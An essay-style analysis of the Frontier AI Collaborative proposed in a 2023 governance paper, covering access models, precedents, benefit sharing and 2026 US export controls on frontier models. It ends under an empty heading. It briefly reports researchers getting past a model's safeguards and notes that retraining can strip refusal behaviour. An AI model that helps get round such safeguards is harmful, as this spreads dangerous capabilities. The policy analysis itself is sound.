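# The Frontier AI Collaborative proposed in "International Institutions for Advanced AI" (2023)

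## What the 2023 paper proposed

The Frontier AI Collaborative is a proposed international organisation that would build some of the world's most capable AI systems, or obtain them from the companies that do, and open them to countries that might otherwise go without. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a white paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, describes it as one of four organisations that governments might need as AI grows more powerful. The paper covers the Collaborative in about two pages, which outline its purposes and likely problems but give few of the details that a founding treaty would have to settle.

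Eleven people wrote the paper. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe worked at Google DeepMind, and Miles Brundage at OpenAI. Robert Trager was at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The other six were affiliated with universities: Yoshua Bengio in Montréal, Allison Carnegie at Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard, Margaret Levi at Stanford, Duncan Snidal at Oxford, and Gillian Hadfield in Toronto, who also did contract work for OpenAI. So five of the eleven worked for companies that a Collaborative would probably have to buy from or compete with.

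Google DeepMind announced the paper on 11 July 2023, during a debate about whether AI needed its own international bodies. Ho (2023) notes in a summary also titled *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the UN Secretary-General had discussed a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear power. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had proposed a joint AI project similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ho (2023) wrote in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, the announcement of the paper, that such analogies are a useful start but that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology.

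### From functions to institutions

Ho and colleagues first ask which benefits and risks of AI need to be handled internationally, then what tasks that would involve, and only then what kind of organisation could take on each one. They identify eight tasks, which they call functions, and sort them into two groups.

| Group | Function | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and diffusion | Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project |
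| | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI |
| | Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| | Distribute and enable access to AI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Rulemaking and enforcement | Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| | Support implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| | Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
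| | Control inputs such as computing power and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess what is known about AI's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries adopt them, and possibly check that they comply. The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse.

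That leaves the Collaborative with two functions. In the second, Ho and colleagues include not only providing software but also raising a country's absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and local businesses it needs to benefit much from a technology. They also list existing international efforts for each function discussed in the paper. They name four for building consensus, including the work of the OECD and the G7, but none for either of the Collaborative's functions. They do mention two ventures, one British and one American, that might eventually grow into joint development of frontier systems.

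The idea of pooling frontier AI among countries was not new in 2023. Ho and colleagues refer to several earlier proposals, including Hogarth's and one from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate their foreign assistance to promote AI that fits democratic values, according to *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of forty-nine such proposals.

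### How the Collaborative would work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Acquiring one system would therefore hardly be enough for a Collaborative.

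It would also be expensive. Ho and colleagues illustrate the cost with an April 2023 news report about a four-year, $5 billion plan by Anthropic, a leading AI company. They therefore suggest an international public-private partnership that would draw on industry's existing resources. The Collaborative could sign contracts with AI companies for access to their models, or pay them to develop something the market was not supplying. Member states and international development programmes would pool the money. Local businesses, charities and the governments of the receiving countries would help the Collaborative find out what people need and what stands in their way. It could then set prices that poorer users can afford, and pay for training and infrastructure. The aims would be to bring the benefits of AI to underserved societies and, "more speculatively", to steady relations between states that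 are competing over AI.

What a member country would receive depends on the kind of access. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People often call these models open source, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most come without the data and the training process. A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

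Most companies that keep their weights private sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model over the internet and receive its answers. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can check who the customer is, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general approach on this. Structured access lets people use a model in controlled ways, suited to their needs and to the risk, without giving them enough information to rebuild it. Some controls limit who may use the model and for what. Others stop users from modifying or reproducing it, since a user who could retrain the model could remove every other safeguard. Shevlane gives GPT-3 as an early example. OpenAI offered this language model only to approved users, partly for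 commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. A Collaborative that used structured access might let a health ministry query a model through an API and let a vetted research team examine it more deeply.

Such controls would matter to the Collaborative because general-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A system that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone find poisons. Shevlane adds that the problem extends even to systems designed purely for good ends, because users can modify them. Ho and colleagues call the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors "proliferation" or "diffusion", and they count it among the main difficulties that a Collaborative would face.

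### Acquiring AI or developing it

Ho and colleagues do not settle whether the Collaborative would develop AI itself or acquire it. In the introduction, they describe a Collaborative that "develops and distributes cutting-edge AI", but in the conclusion they describe one that "acquires and distributes AI systems". The section in between allows for either, with a Collaborative that "could acquire or develop and then distribute" them.

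The paper's summary table gives slightly more support to distributing frontier AI than to developing it. It sets the eight functions against four objectives and marks each pairing "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Both development and distribution get a "No" for harmonising regulation and a "Maybe" for ensuring safe development and use and for managing geopolitical risk. They differ only on spreading beneficial technology, where distribution gets a "Yes" and development a "Maybe". This matches the text, where Ho and colleagues write that joint development for underserved communities may be appropriate "in some cases".

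An organisation that buys access to frontier models avoids most of the expense of developing them. Development requires enormous amounts of computing power, which very few countries have. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by VijayRaghavan and co-authors, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. It says that mid-sized economies probably cannot reach the frontier on their own. A group of such countries could pool their computing power, but they would start from a small base unless the United States or China joined.

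A Collaborative that buys access to models depends on the companies that sell it. One reason Ho and colleagues give for having a Collaborative is that companies may refuse outsiders deep access to their models in order to protect their secrets. A Collaborative that only bought API access would face the same refusal, unless its size won it better terms. It could try to license a copy of the weights, which it would then have to guard. Ho and colleagues seem to expect it to hold some weights, since they mention "restrictions on the movement of Collaborative model weights".

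There is also reason to think that development matters more for the speculative, geopolitical purpose than for the plain one. Buying access might be quite enough for a programme that supplies farmers or clinics with useful software. It is much less clear that this would be enough for the Collaborative to act as a neutral coalition with technological power of its own, because a company, or the government of the country where it is based, could cut off the coalition's access. The table does not reflect this difference, as its entries for geopolitical risk match.

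### Four precedents

Ho and colleagues name four organisations that a Collaborative could draw inspiration from. Here too, some are meant to buy a technology and others to control it.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is the clearest example of buying. It pays for innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in low-income countries. Its best-known tool is the advance market commitment, a promise to buy a vaccine on agreed terms once someone has made it. An AI version might commit money in advance for, say, a model that works well in languages the market neglects. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, also a public-private partnership, raises money from governments and private donors to finance programmes against the three diseases in affected countries.

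The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, a sensitive material, which the IAEA owns and keeps at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Eligible member states can turn to it as a last resort if exceptional circumstances interrupt the supply to a power station. *International AI Institutions* classes Gavi and the Global Fund as bodies that distribute benefits without restriction and the fuel bank as one that sets conditions, the usual arrangement where recipients could misuse what they get. Frontier AI would seem to call for conditions too, since recipients could also misuse it.

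A US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an Atomic Development Authority in March 1946, in a report written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Authority was never created. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), it would have owned and controlled all the world's uranium and thorium mining, overseen nuclear research and production, carried out inspections, and licensed countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. The committee insisted that the Authority stand "in the very forefront of technical competence", because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports a Collaborative that develops its own systems, or at least employs people who could.

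The Authority is a less encouraging precedent. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added sanctions that no country could veto, and the United States would have begun to destroy its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan immediately. Ho and colleagues, who include Dafoe, take the precedent from Zaidi and Dafoe's history, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who have applied the episode to AI mostly treat it as a warning. One lesson Hatz reports is that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. A Collaborative that relied on American companies could easily look like such a scheme to China.

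### What the paper leaves open

Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Collaborative should be a new organisation or a new task for an existing one. They also do not claim that their division of eight functions among four institutions is the best. They write that a Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and that with more money it could become a world-leading Safety Project itself.

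"International Institutions for Advanced AI" also leaves membership undecided. It suggests that the Collaborative may need to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have joined a governance regime, a set of international rules on AI that states agree to follow. It does not name the states or specify who would make that judgment. It includes no budget or voting rule, and it does not settle how much say companies would have relative to governments, which users would get API access, or which users, if any, would get the model weights.

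The Collaborative proposal's lack of detail is typical of its kind. *International AI Institutions* found most of the proposals it examined vague, without the specific attributes an institution would need to secure AI's benefits and curb its risks.

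## Why widen access, and whether access would help

Ho and colleagues give the Collaborative two purposes, spreading beneficial technology and stabilising relations between states. They rest on different arguments and need to be tested separately, because a programme could help millions of farmers without easing any rivalry between governments.

### Spreading beneficial technology

The argument about beneficial technology has four premises:

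1. Advanced AI could do a great deal of good in poorer societies.
2. Most societies cannot afford to develop it, so they depend on what private companies offer.
3. What the companies offer may suit those societies badly, cost too much, or come without the deep access that local developers need.
4. Countries that pool their money could close these gaps faster or better than they do now.

Later evidence supports much of the third premise. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that most leading models work best for English speakers and have performance and bias problems in other languages. They add that ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide in January 2025. A year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. The limits on deep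 access that protect a company's secrets may also stop someone from building, say, a diagnostic tool for rural clinics.

Only the fourth premise calls for an institution, and Ho and colleagues point to Gavi to support it. A poor country that buys vaccines alone has little bargaining power because its order is small. Gavi combines the demand of dozens of such countries with donors' money, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys most of the vaccines. Manufacturers will accept a lower price per dose in return for a large, predictable order.

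Advance market commitments address an earlier problem. A company has to pay for research and factories before it sells anything. Once it has spent the money, buyers can press for a price that barely covers production, so a company that expects this may never invest. Under an advance market commitment, donors commit in advance to pay extra for a vaccine that meets a set standard, and the manufacturer agrees in return to keep supplying it cheaply. Donors pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, to be paid only if someone produced a suitable one. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for an initial share of their supply and could charge no more than $3.50 after that.

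Suppose that adapting an AI model to the languages of one region costs $10 million, and each country there will pay at most $1 million, so none will commission the work alone. If twelve countries split the cost, each pays about $833,000. If two drop out, the remaining ten can still cover the cost at $1 million each, but if three drop out, the rest won't pay enough. Every government therefore has some reason to let the others pay. A Collaborative could discourage this by giving the adapted model only to contributors.

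A company could also spend the $10 million itself and then try to sell to all twelve governments, but they might bargain the price down or not buy at all. An advance market commitment removes that risk.

The comparison with vaccines is imperfect. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a bulk order saves little on manufacture, and the gain comes from sharing the one-off cost of adapting the model. Each query still takes computing power. A standard for whether a model "works well" in a language is also harder to write than a standard for a vaccine. General-purpose models improve so quickly that one might handle the region's languages before the twelve governments sign an agreement.

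### Access without absorptive capacity

Ho and colleagues doubt that access would achieve much by itself, because the obstacles underserved populations face "run much deeper than access alone". Building a country's capacity to absorb the technology as well would take substantial resources. They conclude that a Collaborative may be a viable way to spread AI's benefits, but question whether it would do more for poor communities than other development programmes.

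An affordable model in the right language would not help a village without an internet connection, and would do little for a hospital that cannot hire anyone to install it. Figures collected by Dennis and colleagues give these concerns some support. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of the population was online in 2023, and a study of the region found that 47 per cent of people in cities had access, compared with 12 per cent in the countryside. Skilled people also leave, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

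Dennis and colleagues use the term benefit sharing for efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They distinguish three routes:

- **Resources:** computing power, data, technical talent and information about how to train models.
- **Access to AI systems:** subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, or open-weight models.
- **Money:** a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

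The Collaborative would mainly provide access, with some help on resources. Money has an advantage over both because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. This makes it harder to show that a Collaborative would be better than other development spending. If donors were paying in the example above, the twelve countries might prefer $10 million worth of clinics or internet cables to a language model.

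Money is also hard to raise. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing of any kind may prove intractable, because governments and companies would have to bear costs for other people's benefit. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. For companies, giving away profits on a large scale might conflict with their duties to shareholders.

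### What cheap and open models have changed

Benefit sharing may also be redundant if the market spreads AI widely on its own. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, though not in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all. Heavier use was still expensive for many, though prices were falling fast. Companies charge API customers by the token, a fragment of text. A month's moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a million tokens in and a million out, cost about $18, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia.

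The argument that the Collaborative would be redundant has grown stronger since 2023, because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Open models largely resolve the complaint about deep access, and they also help with poor fit. The Indian government's IndiaAI programme builds local applications on them, and the company Cohere's Aya project has gathered training data in dozens of neglected languages. Open models only partly resolve the complaint about price, because users still need computers to run them.

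Much of the first purpose therefore no longer requires a special organisation to obtain frontier AI. Adaptation, computing power, connections and training still need funding, but a development fund could pay for them without holding any frontier models.

Dennis and colleagues similarly recommend that those who want to promote development start now with low-risk measures, chiefly basic digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. For more ambitious schemes, they suggest a dedicated forum, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they want poorer countries to have a real part in the decisions.

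Some money is already going to this kind of work. The largest venture is probably Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that supports open data and tools for public purposes. It started in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Dennis and colleagues mention two smaller pledges: £80 million from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners for AI-driven development in Africa, and $100 million under the American government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. In 2024, the UN's AI Advisory Body recommended a global fund for AI.

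Current AI's initial $400 million would pay for forty language adaptations at the price in the example, but it would not be enough to train frontier models. Dennis and colleagues expected the computing power for a single frontier training run to cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

### Access as a way to steady relations between states

The more speculative purpose, which Ho and colleagues describe as "legitimate international access" to powerful AI, depends much more on frontier AI. They suggest that a "sufficiently ambitious, responsible and legitimately governed" Collaborative could reduce instability in several ways.

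The Collaborative could offer membership, and with it safe technology, to countries that join a governance regime. They might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Robert Trager, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had analysed such a bargain with Eoghan Stafford in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). They argued that a state with no hope of catching up gains by accepting limits in exchange for the leader's technology, because it gives up a race it would have lost anyway and gets something it could not have built. The leader benefits if the deal prevents a hurried, careless programme elsewhere, since an accident there could do harm across borders.

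The bargain is less attractive to a state that thinks it can win the AI race, so it might bring in many small and middle-sized countries while doing little about the rivalry between the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues also point to models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing finished applications seems less likely to have this effect than sharing the knowledge needed to build a frontier model.

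A Collaborative might also make falling behind less dangerous. If a neutral coalition had strong AI of its own, a state that lost the race would not be at the winner's mercy, and power would be less concentrated among the competitors. Both effects require the coalition to have AI near the frontier and keep it when relations worsen.

Finally, Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative's technology could give experts a head start in studying threats that other AI systems are likely to pose. The Collaborative could also use its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation or check compliance with AI rules. Ho and colleagues consider this especially useful if training costs fall sharply and many groups become able to build dangerous models. They cite estimates that the cost of the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold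 every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, so the head start would be short but perhaps long enough to fix the worst weaknesses.

All of this depends on promises that the leading states may not keep. Dennis and colleagues observe that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. If a leading state withdraws benefits that other states had planned on, those states can end up more vulnerable than if they had never been offered the benefits. Powerful states could also use access to coerce others, much as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure extract concessions today. This creates a tension in the 2023 proposal, because a reward for joining a governance regime can also be withheld from countries that refuse. Whether that is a fair incentive or coercion depends largely on who wrote the rules. Dennis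 and colleagues add that sharing may be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is when this purpose would matter most.

### The American restrictions of 2026

This worry became concrete in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed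 available.

The order was a letter to one company requiring a licence for any export of the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

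The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

OpenAI was also affected. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and complained that such a process keeps the best tools from users and "global partners" who need them. The government lifted that restriction in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Later that month, CNBC's sources said that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access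 to frontier AI models*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that even allies had to wait for Washington's decision on the models most capable in cybersecurity.

These interruptions lasted weeks and did little to weaken the case for spreading beneficial technology. A clinic that relied on an older Claude model would have been unaffected. The interruptions were more serious for the geopolitical purpose. A Collaborative that bought API access to Fable 5 would have lost it on 12 June along with everyone else. Its foreign staff would have been barred from access even in a Washington office, and it would have needed a licence to take a copy of the weights abroad. The interruptions directly threatened the protective work that Ho and colleagues had in mind, because Mythos 5 was meant for finding and fixing security flaws. Losing it hampered the cyber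 capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The episode makes guaranteed access more desirable, and so a better reward for joining a governance regime. It also means that a contract with an American company cannot guarantee access. A Collaborative would need a commitment from the US government that would hold even when officials saw a security threat.

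VijayRaghavan and co-authors' case against dependency points towards the alternative of the Collaborative developing its own systems. But it would still be subject to American export controls. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. An international Collaborative would probably need the US government's permission to build a data centre in Brazil with such chips.

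## Sharing powerful AI without spreading its dangers

The Collaborative is meant to spread the benefits of AI, which requires getting useful technology to many people, and to steady relations between states, which requires giving a broad coalition access to cutting-edge systems. Ho and colleagues warn that this may be hard to do without also spreading dangerous technology around the world if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to copy.

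A model can spread when someone steals its weights, which gives them the model itself, or when someone imitates it by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Ho and colleagues cite Alpaca, a language model that Stanford researchers made by imitation in 2023. An imitation is usually weaker than the original, but making one requires only an ordinary user account.

Dennis and colleagues point out that narrow applications, such as those in farming or health care, raise fewer dual-use concerns than general-purpose systems. A program that identifies crop diseases, for example, has little use as a weapon.

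Protective uses make the problem worse. Ho and colleagues expect that engineers would have to build protective systems from highly capable general-purpose models, so the systems themselves "may pose an exceptional misuse risk". Software repair is the clearest case, because repairing a flaw requires finding it, and an attacker needs the same information. A model that gets better at protecting a power grid's software could therefore also do more damage to a grid.

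Dennis and colleagues add that security standards become harder to keep uniform as more organisations, of more kinds, get access. Having more developers near the frontier may also increase the pressure to cut safety testing and release products first. The resulting harm could cross borders and fall hardest on poorer countries, which have less money to prevent or respond to it. They think this harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

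### The paper's remedies

Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate and members who understand the risks of present and future models. Members would then know from the start why it might refuse to hand over a model or restrict the movement of its weights. Every control reduces what some member receives. A government that joined to obtain frontier AI has a reason to press for looser rules if it finds out later that it will never hold the weights.

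Their other remedy, excluding states that might misuse AI or have not joined a governance regime, has a drawback that emerges from the paper's discussion of the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues write there that rules may matter most for countries whose companies are at the frontier, and they warn that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring in others later.

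The threat of exclusion has the least effect on the states that matter most, a weakness it shares with the bargain that Trager and Stafford described. A country with its own frontier developers loses little by staying out, yet its absence could make the regime almost pointless. The threat probably works best on countries that have no such developers now but might become able to build dangerous models as training gets cheaper. If entry depended on conduct rather than a list of banned states, a rival could at least join later.

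Ho and colleagues call it "unclear" whether the Collaborative is a viable way to keep AI technology under legitimate control. It would have to pursue systems powerful enough to affect international stability while managing their spread. Whether it could do both depends largely on what it shares.

### One model shared in four ways

If the Collaborative had a model that found software flaws better than anything else available to its members, it could publish the weights, license them to member governments, offer the model through an API, or keep the model private and release only patches.

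| Form of sharing | What members gain | What can leak | Purpose served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, free to modify | The whole model, to everyone, for good | Spreading beneficial technology |
| Weights licensed to member governments | The model on their own computers | The whole model, if one copy escapes | Steadying relations between states |
| API | Answers about their own software | Flaws found by dishonest users; some of the model's skill, through imitation | Both, in part |
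| Repairs only | Safer software | The flaws that the repairs reveal | Protection, and so stability |

Open release would help any hospital, software company or criminal with the computers to run the model. It would not reward anyone for joining a governance regime, since outsiders would get the same model.

With licensed weights, member governments could use the model to examine secret code without showing the code to anyone, and no supplier could switch the model off. But every copy would need guarding against theft. If each of twenty sites independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A member government might also use the model for its own attacks, which protecting the copies from theft would not prevent.

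An API lets people use a model while its weights stay in one place, and Anthropic's handling of its cyber-capable models in 2026 suggests how a Collaborative could share access this way. Starting in April, the company gave a preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. A Collaborative could run a similar scheme, starting with its members' national cybersecurity agencies.

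Such safeguards are imperfect. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's protections in June, Anthropic added a filter that stops their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop a new technique. Members would also have to send their code to the provider, which a defence ministry may refuse to do, and the host government could still cut off the service.

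The Collaborative would share the least by giving members only fixes for software flaws. Anthropic took a step in this direction in August by offering Mythos 5 to companies' security teams as a scanning service with mandatory human review (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*). But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The Collaborative would therefore have to write fixes and also help members install them quickly.

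Members would need a great deal of trust in the staff, who could save some of the flaws they find for a government's spies instead of reporting them. The arrangement also suits only problems whose solutions everyone can reuse, such as repairing a flaw. A tutoring or medical model has to answer new questions every day, so its users need at least an API.

### Fuel without the enrichment plant

The IAEA's fuel bank similarly separates a product from the means of making it. Low-enriched uranium can run a power station, but a bomb normally needs uranium enriched much further. A country that can count on a supply of fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also produce material for weapons. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* describes the bank partly as a way to dissuade countries from building such plants.

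The IAEA supplies uranium from the bank only to countries that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets it verify what they do with their nuclear material, and only if its latest report on the country found no diversion of that material. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

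Licensed model weights do not allow this separation, because a government that holds them has something closer to the enrichment plant than to the fuel. API access is more like supplying fuel, because users get answers and have to come back for more, which gives them a continuing reason to follow the rules. But unlike a stock of uranium, which does not help its owner build an enrichment plant, a stock of answers can help train another model. Dennis and colleagues think it might be possible to share AI without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be difficult and the benefits to be limited. Removing those capabilities from the flaw-finding model would leave nothing to share.

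The fuel bank is also a modest precedent. Countries remain free to develop their own fuel facilities, and the plant that stores the uranium said nobody had requested any since the bank opened in December 2019, according to the Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still be useful, because a reserve can reassure countries that never draw on it. An AI version might stay out of the market and serve only members whose suppliers had cut them off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. It would need its own copy of a capable model, stored where the supplier's government could not shut it down.

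The Atomic Development Authority would have gone much further, keeping the dangerous work to itself and licensing countries to do the rest. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee hoped to make some nuclear fuel safe to hand out by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in material that makes it harder to use in a weapon. The nearest equivalent in AI is to train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights. A user can often undo this with some retraining, which is far easier than purifying uranium. An AI body like the Authority would therefore have to keep the weights to itself and license only particular uses.

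### Between an open laboratory and a closed monopoly

The Authority's plan depended on control of the world's uranium. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a comparable monopoly for AI. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would do so at a highly secure site cut off from the internet. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations. They would share in the benefits without holding the models. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which cost little to share with one more country once someone has checked that they are safe.

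Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may reduce security. They would therefore let many countries take part in the ban but only a few in the most sensitive research. They do not discuss whether the ban is politically feasible.

In an almost opposite proposal, LAION, a German association that builds open datasets for training AI, called for a publicly funded and democratically governed laboratory to build large AI models, according to Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023). The petition, which had 3,627 signatures according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), asked for 100,000 advanced AI chips to train open-source models. Releasing models openly would remove the need to trust a gatekeeper, but it would also make it impossible to withdraw a dangerous model.

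A plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, falls between the two. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a European-led institution should begin by publishing its models. Once a model was too risky to publish, the institution would license the weights to qualified firms in return for research funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and sell only access, possibly sharing the income among member countries. Its research would have two security tiers, and in-house teams would do nearly all the work in the upper tier, with very little outside collaboration.

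The Collaborative could adopt a similar tiered policy. Ho and colleagues want limits on moving model weights, which rule out LAION's approach for the most dangerous models, but they don't propose a monopoly like MAGIC's. A tiered policy depends on someone recognising a dangerous capability before release, because the Collaborative cannot return a model to a stricter tier once people have downloaded it. Without a monopoly, the Collaborative also could not stop another developer from publishing what it had held back.

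### Who gets the full model

Every arrangement short of open release gives some people the full model and everyone else a restricted service. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, regards this as a greater danger than open release in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was criticising proposals to license AI developers, above all a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". Five of the white paper's authors, Ho, Barnhart, Trager, Brundage and Hadfield, also worked on the Collaborative proposal.

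Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can for a computer or a pen, so a regulator who insists on safety will limit most people to a narrow service. Those with the full model can study it, retrain it and use it to build better models, so their lead grows. Everyone who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, train a rival model, or take over the organisation that has them. The restrictions therefore favour the rich and the unscrupulous. Howard would rather give everyone access and regulate harmful uses, because he thinks most people are not malicious and could use the models to defend themselves.

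A Collaborative that sent its members only repairs would fit this description fairly well, because its staff, and possibly the country that hosted it, would have the full model. Dennis and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that even well-meant safety measures can consolidate power, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

The best reply to Howard is that the Collaborative would change who controls powerful AI. He mainly fears a handful of companies with no outside check on them. In the Collaborative, many governments would have votes and inspectors, which is a check that neither companies nor open release can provide. Publishing the weights would not make countries equal, because those with the most computing power can do the most with them. But this reply depends on the Collaborative's voting rules, which Ho and colleagues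 don't specify. If two or three rich members ran it, Howard's objection would still hold.

His confidence in defenders also seems less justified for software than for some other threats. An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to repair all the important ones and get millions of people to install the updates. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise with a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some called "Black October". He notes that emergency responders were strained but takes this as a sign that the system was working.

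### How long a restriction lasts

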